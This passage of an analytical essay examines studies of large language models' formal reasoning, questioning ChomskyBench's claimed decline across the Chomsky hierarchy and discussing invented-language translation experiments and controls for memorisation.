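Instead of renaming symbols, *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* relies mostly on newly written problems. Its benchmark, ChomskyBench, has 115 tasks, about 15% from textbooks and 85% written by the researchers. They conclude that accuracy falls steadily for every model as the tasks move up the hierarchy. These are some of the scores behind that conclusion, with context-free tasks divided into deterministic ones, where a stack machine never has a choice of moves, and nondeterministic ones:

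| Level | o3 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3% | 25.0% | 41.7% | 22% |
| Deterministic context-free | 20.7% | 6.9% | 20.7% | 13% |
| Nondeterministic context-free | 28.6% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 16% |
| Context-sensitive | 25.0% | 21.4% | 14.3% | 10% |
| Recursively enumerable | 21.7% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 11% |

On average, the 12 models do best on regular tasks and somewhat worse on context-sensitive tasks than on context-free ones, but the decline isn't steady. Only Qwen3-235B gets worse at every step from regular to context-sensitive tasks. o3 and GPT-5 do better on context-sensitive tasks than on deterministic context-free ones, with GPT-5 doing three times as well.

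Each level also has fewer than 30 tasks. o3's scores of 20.7% and 25.0% correspond to solving 6 of 29 and 7 of 28 tasks, a difference of one correct answer. The percentages imply 24, 29, 21, 28 and 23 tasks at the five levels, which add up to 125 rather than 115. o3's reported average of 27.8% is its 32 correct answers divided by 115, and dividing by 125 gives 25.6%.

The researchers also let DeepSeek V3.1 attempt each task 32 times and counted a task as solved if any attempt was right. The model solved 65% of the nondeterministic context-free tasks, 44% of the context-sensitive ones and 14% of the regular ones. The regular tasks should have been the easiest if a language's level determined how hard its tasks were.

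The mismatch arises partly because many tasks ask for details of a machine's run. In the study's sample task, a linear-bounded automaton checks whether abba is an even-length palindrome. The model must report the number of steps, the final state and how many marks of each of two kinds the machine makes, and it gets credit only if all four answers are right. Even-length palindromes form a context-free language, but the task uses a machine from the context-sensitive level. The task's difficulty depends on the length of the run and the complexity of the machine's rules, which the level of the language doesn't determine.

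The sample task's rules are also ambiguous. When the machine is in state q1 and reads an a, they allow it either to keep moving right or to mark the letter and turn back. The program that computes the official answer chooses between these moves using the machine's earlier movements, but the rules in the prompt don't explain how, so a model can't determine the correct move by following them exactly.

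The researchers argue that memorisation didn't affect the results. They checked whether DeepSeek V3.1's repeated answers to a task were suspiciously alike, which would suggest memorisation, and found almost no sign of it. This test can detect a memorised answer, but not whether a model benefits from knowing a textbook language well. Comparing scores on the textbook tasks with scores on the new ones would be more relevant, though with so few textbook tasks the comparison could detect only a large difference.

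Familiarity with terminology seems to differ from skill at following rules. The researchers had DeepSeek V3.1 rate wrong answers by seven models, including itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most models scored about 4 for understanding terms such as "state" and "transition", but lower for applying the transition rules. These ratings are only suggestive, since DeepSeek solved just 12.5% of the tasks itself. But they fit the results of Shelat and colleagues, who tested models that answered every factual question correctly but still built many faulty automata.

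### Invented words and unusual word orders

The translation experiments by Petty and colleagues include a cleaner test of familiarity with particular word orders. Both languages are invented, so a model can't have memorised translations between them. The first language always uses subject–verb–object order, as English does. The second uses subject–object–verb, object–verb–subject or the same order as the first. At least 40% of the world's languages use subject–object–verb, but fewer than 1% use object–verb–subject.

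With the smallest grammars, which had 46 rules, these percentages of translations were exactly right:

| Model | Same order | Subject–object–verb | Object–verb–subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 89.2 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini followed the reordering rules almost perfectly, but the two weaker models mostly failed whenever the order changed. When the order stays the same, a model can translate word by word and ignore the rules for building phrases, so the weaker models' failures may not come from a preference for English word order. The last two columns test this better, because both require reordering but only one produces a common word order. The weaker models failed at both, so their main problem seems to have been rearranging the words rather than the unfamiliarity of the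 result.

GPT-5 could apply a small grammar even when its words were invented. In a separate experiment that varied the size of the grammar, its accuracy fell from 96.7% with 57 rules to 48.7% with 8,037, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 97.5% to 1.3%. The vocabulary was equally new at every size, so unfamiliar words alone can't explain the drop.

GPT-5's scores also differ greatly between the two experiments, and the difference is unexplained. In the word-order experiment, it got only 21.2% right with 8,026 rules and subject–object–verb order, less than half its score in the other experiment under what appear to be nearly the same conditions. Differences between particular sets of grammars, or in some other setting, can evidently affect scores more than word order, which the experiment was designed to study.

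The effect of script is easier to interpret. With Hebrew letters and vowel marks, GPT-5 got no translations right even with the smallest grammars, so handling unfamiliar words can itself be an obstacle. In a test with opaque tokens, a model could likewise apply the grammar correctly but lose points for miscopying a symbol.

### What novelty controls can isolate

If there are enough possible languages, drawing one at random makes it unlikely that a model has memorised the answer. The model can still draw on its knowledge of general methods such as CKY, but a test of rule use doesn't need to exclude that knowledge. The model can also still use a heuristic. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the n-grams had no earlier training on any language, yet those of length 4 or more beat every model on both tasks.

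Renaming the symbols is the best way to keep difficulty constant. If t75 and t104 replace a and b in the five-rule grammar for aⁿbⁿ, CKY still makes 30 rule checks on a four-symbol string. If a model's accuracy then falls, its earlier success depended partly on the familiar symbols, but the new errors could come from handling the tokens rather than misapplying the grammar. If accuracy stays the same, the model may have applied the rules, or it may have recognized aⁿbⁿ despite the new symbols. It may also have used a heuristic that works with any symbols, such as checking that the two symbols appear equally often.

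Changing a rule makes a remembered answer wrong, but it can also make the problem easier or harder. For example, replacing B → b with B → a in the five-rule grammar gives a language that a finite automaton can recognise. A change in the overall score would therefore be hard to interpret, and the model's particular mistakes would be more informative.

An experimenter could separate familiarity from difficulty by matching well-known languages with new ones that have similar numbers of rules and string lengths, and on which simple baselines score similarly. Writing each language in both familiar and opaque symbols would then show whether a model's advantage comes from knowing the language or the notation. None of these studies combines all these controls.

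Shelat and colleagues do describe one mistake that we would expect from a model relying on memory. The expression a\*(a+b)(a+b)\*a, where the plus sign means "or", describes all strings of two or more letters that end in a. A model interpreted it as "ending with a", a standard textbook language. Careless simplification could produce the same mistake. The two languages differ only on the one-letter string "a", so a membership test that left out that string would miss the error.
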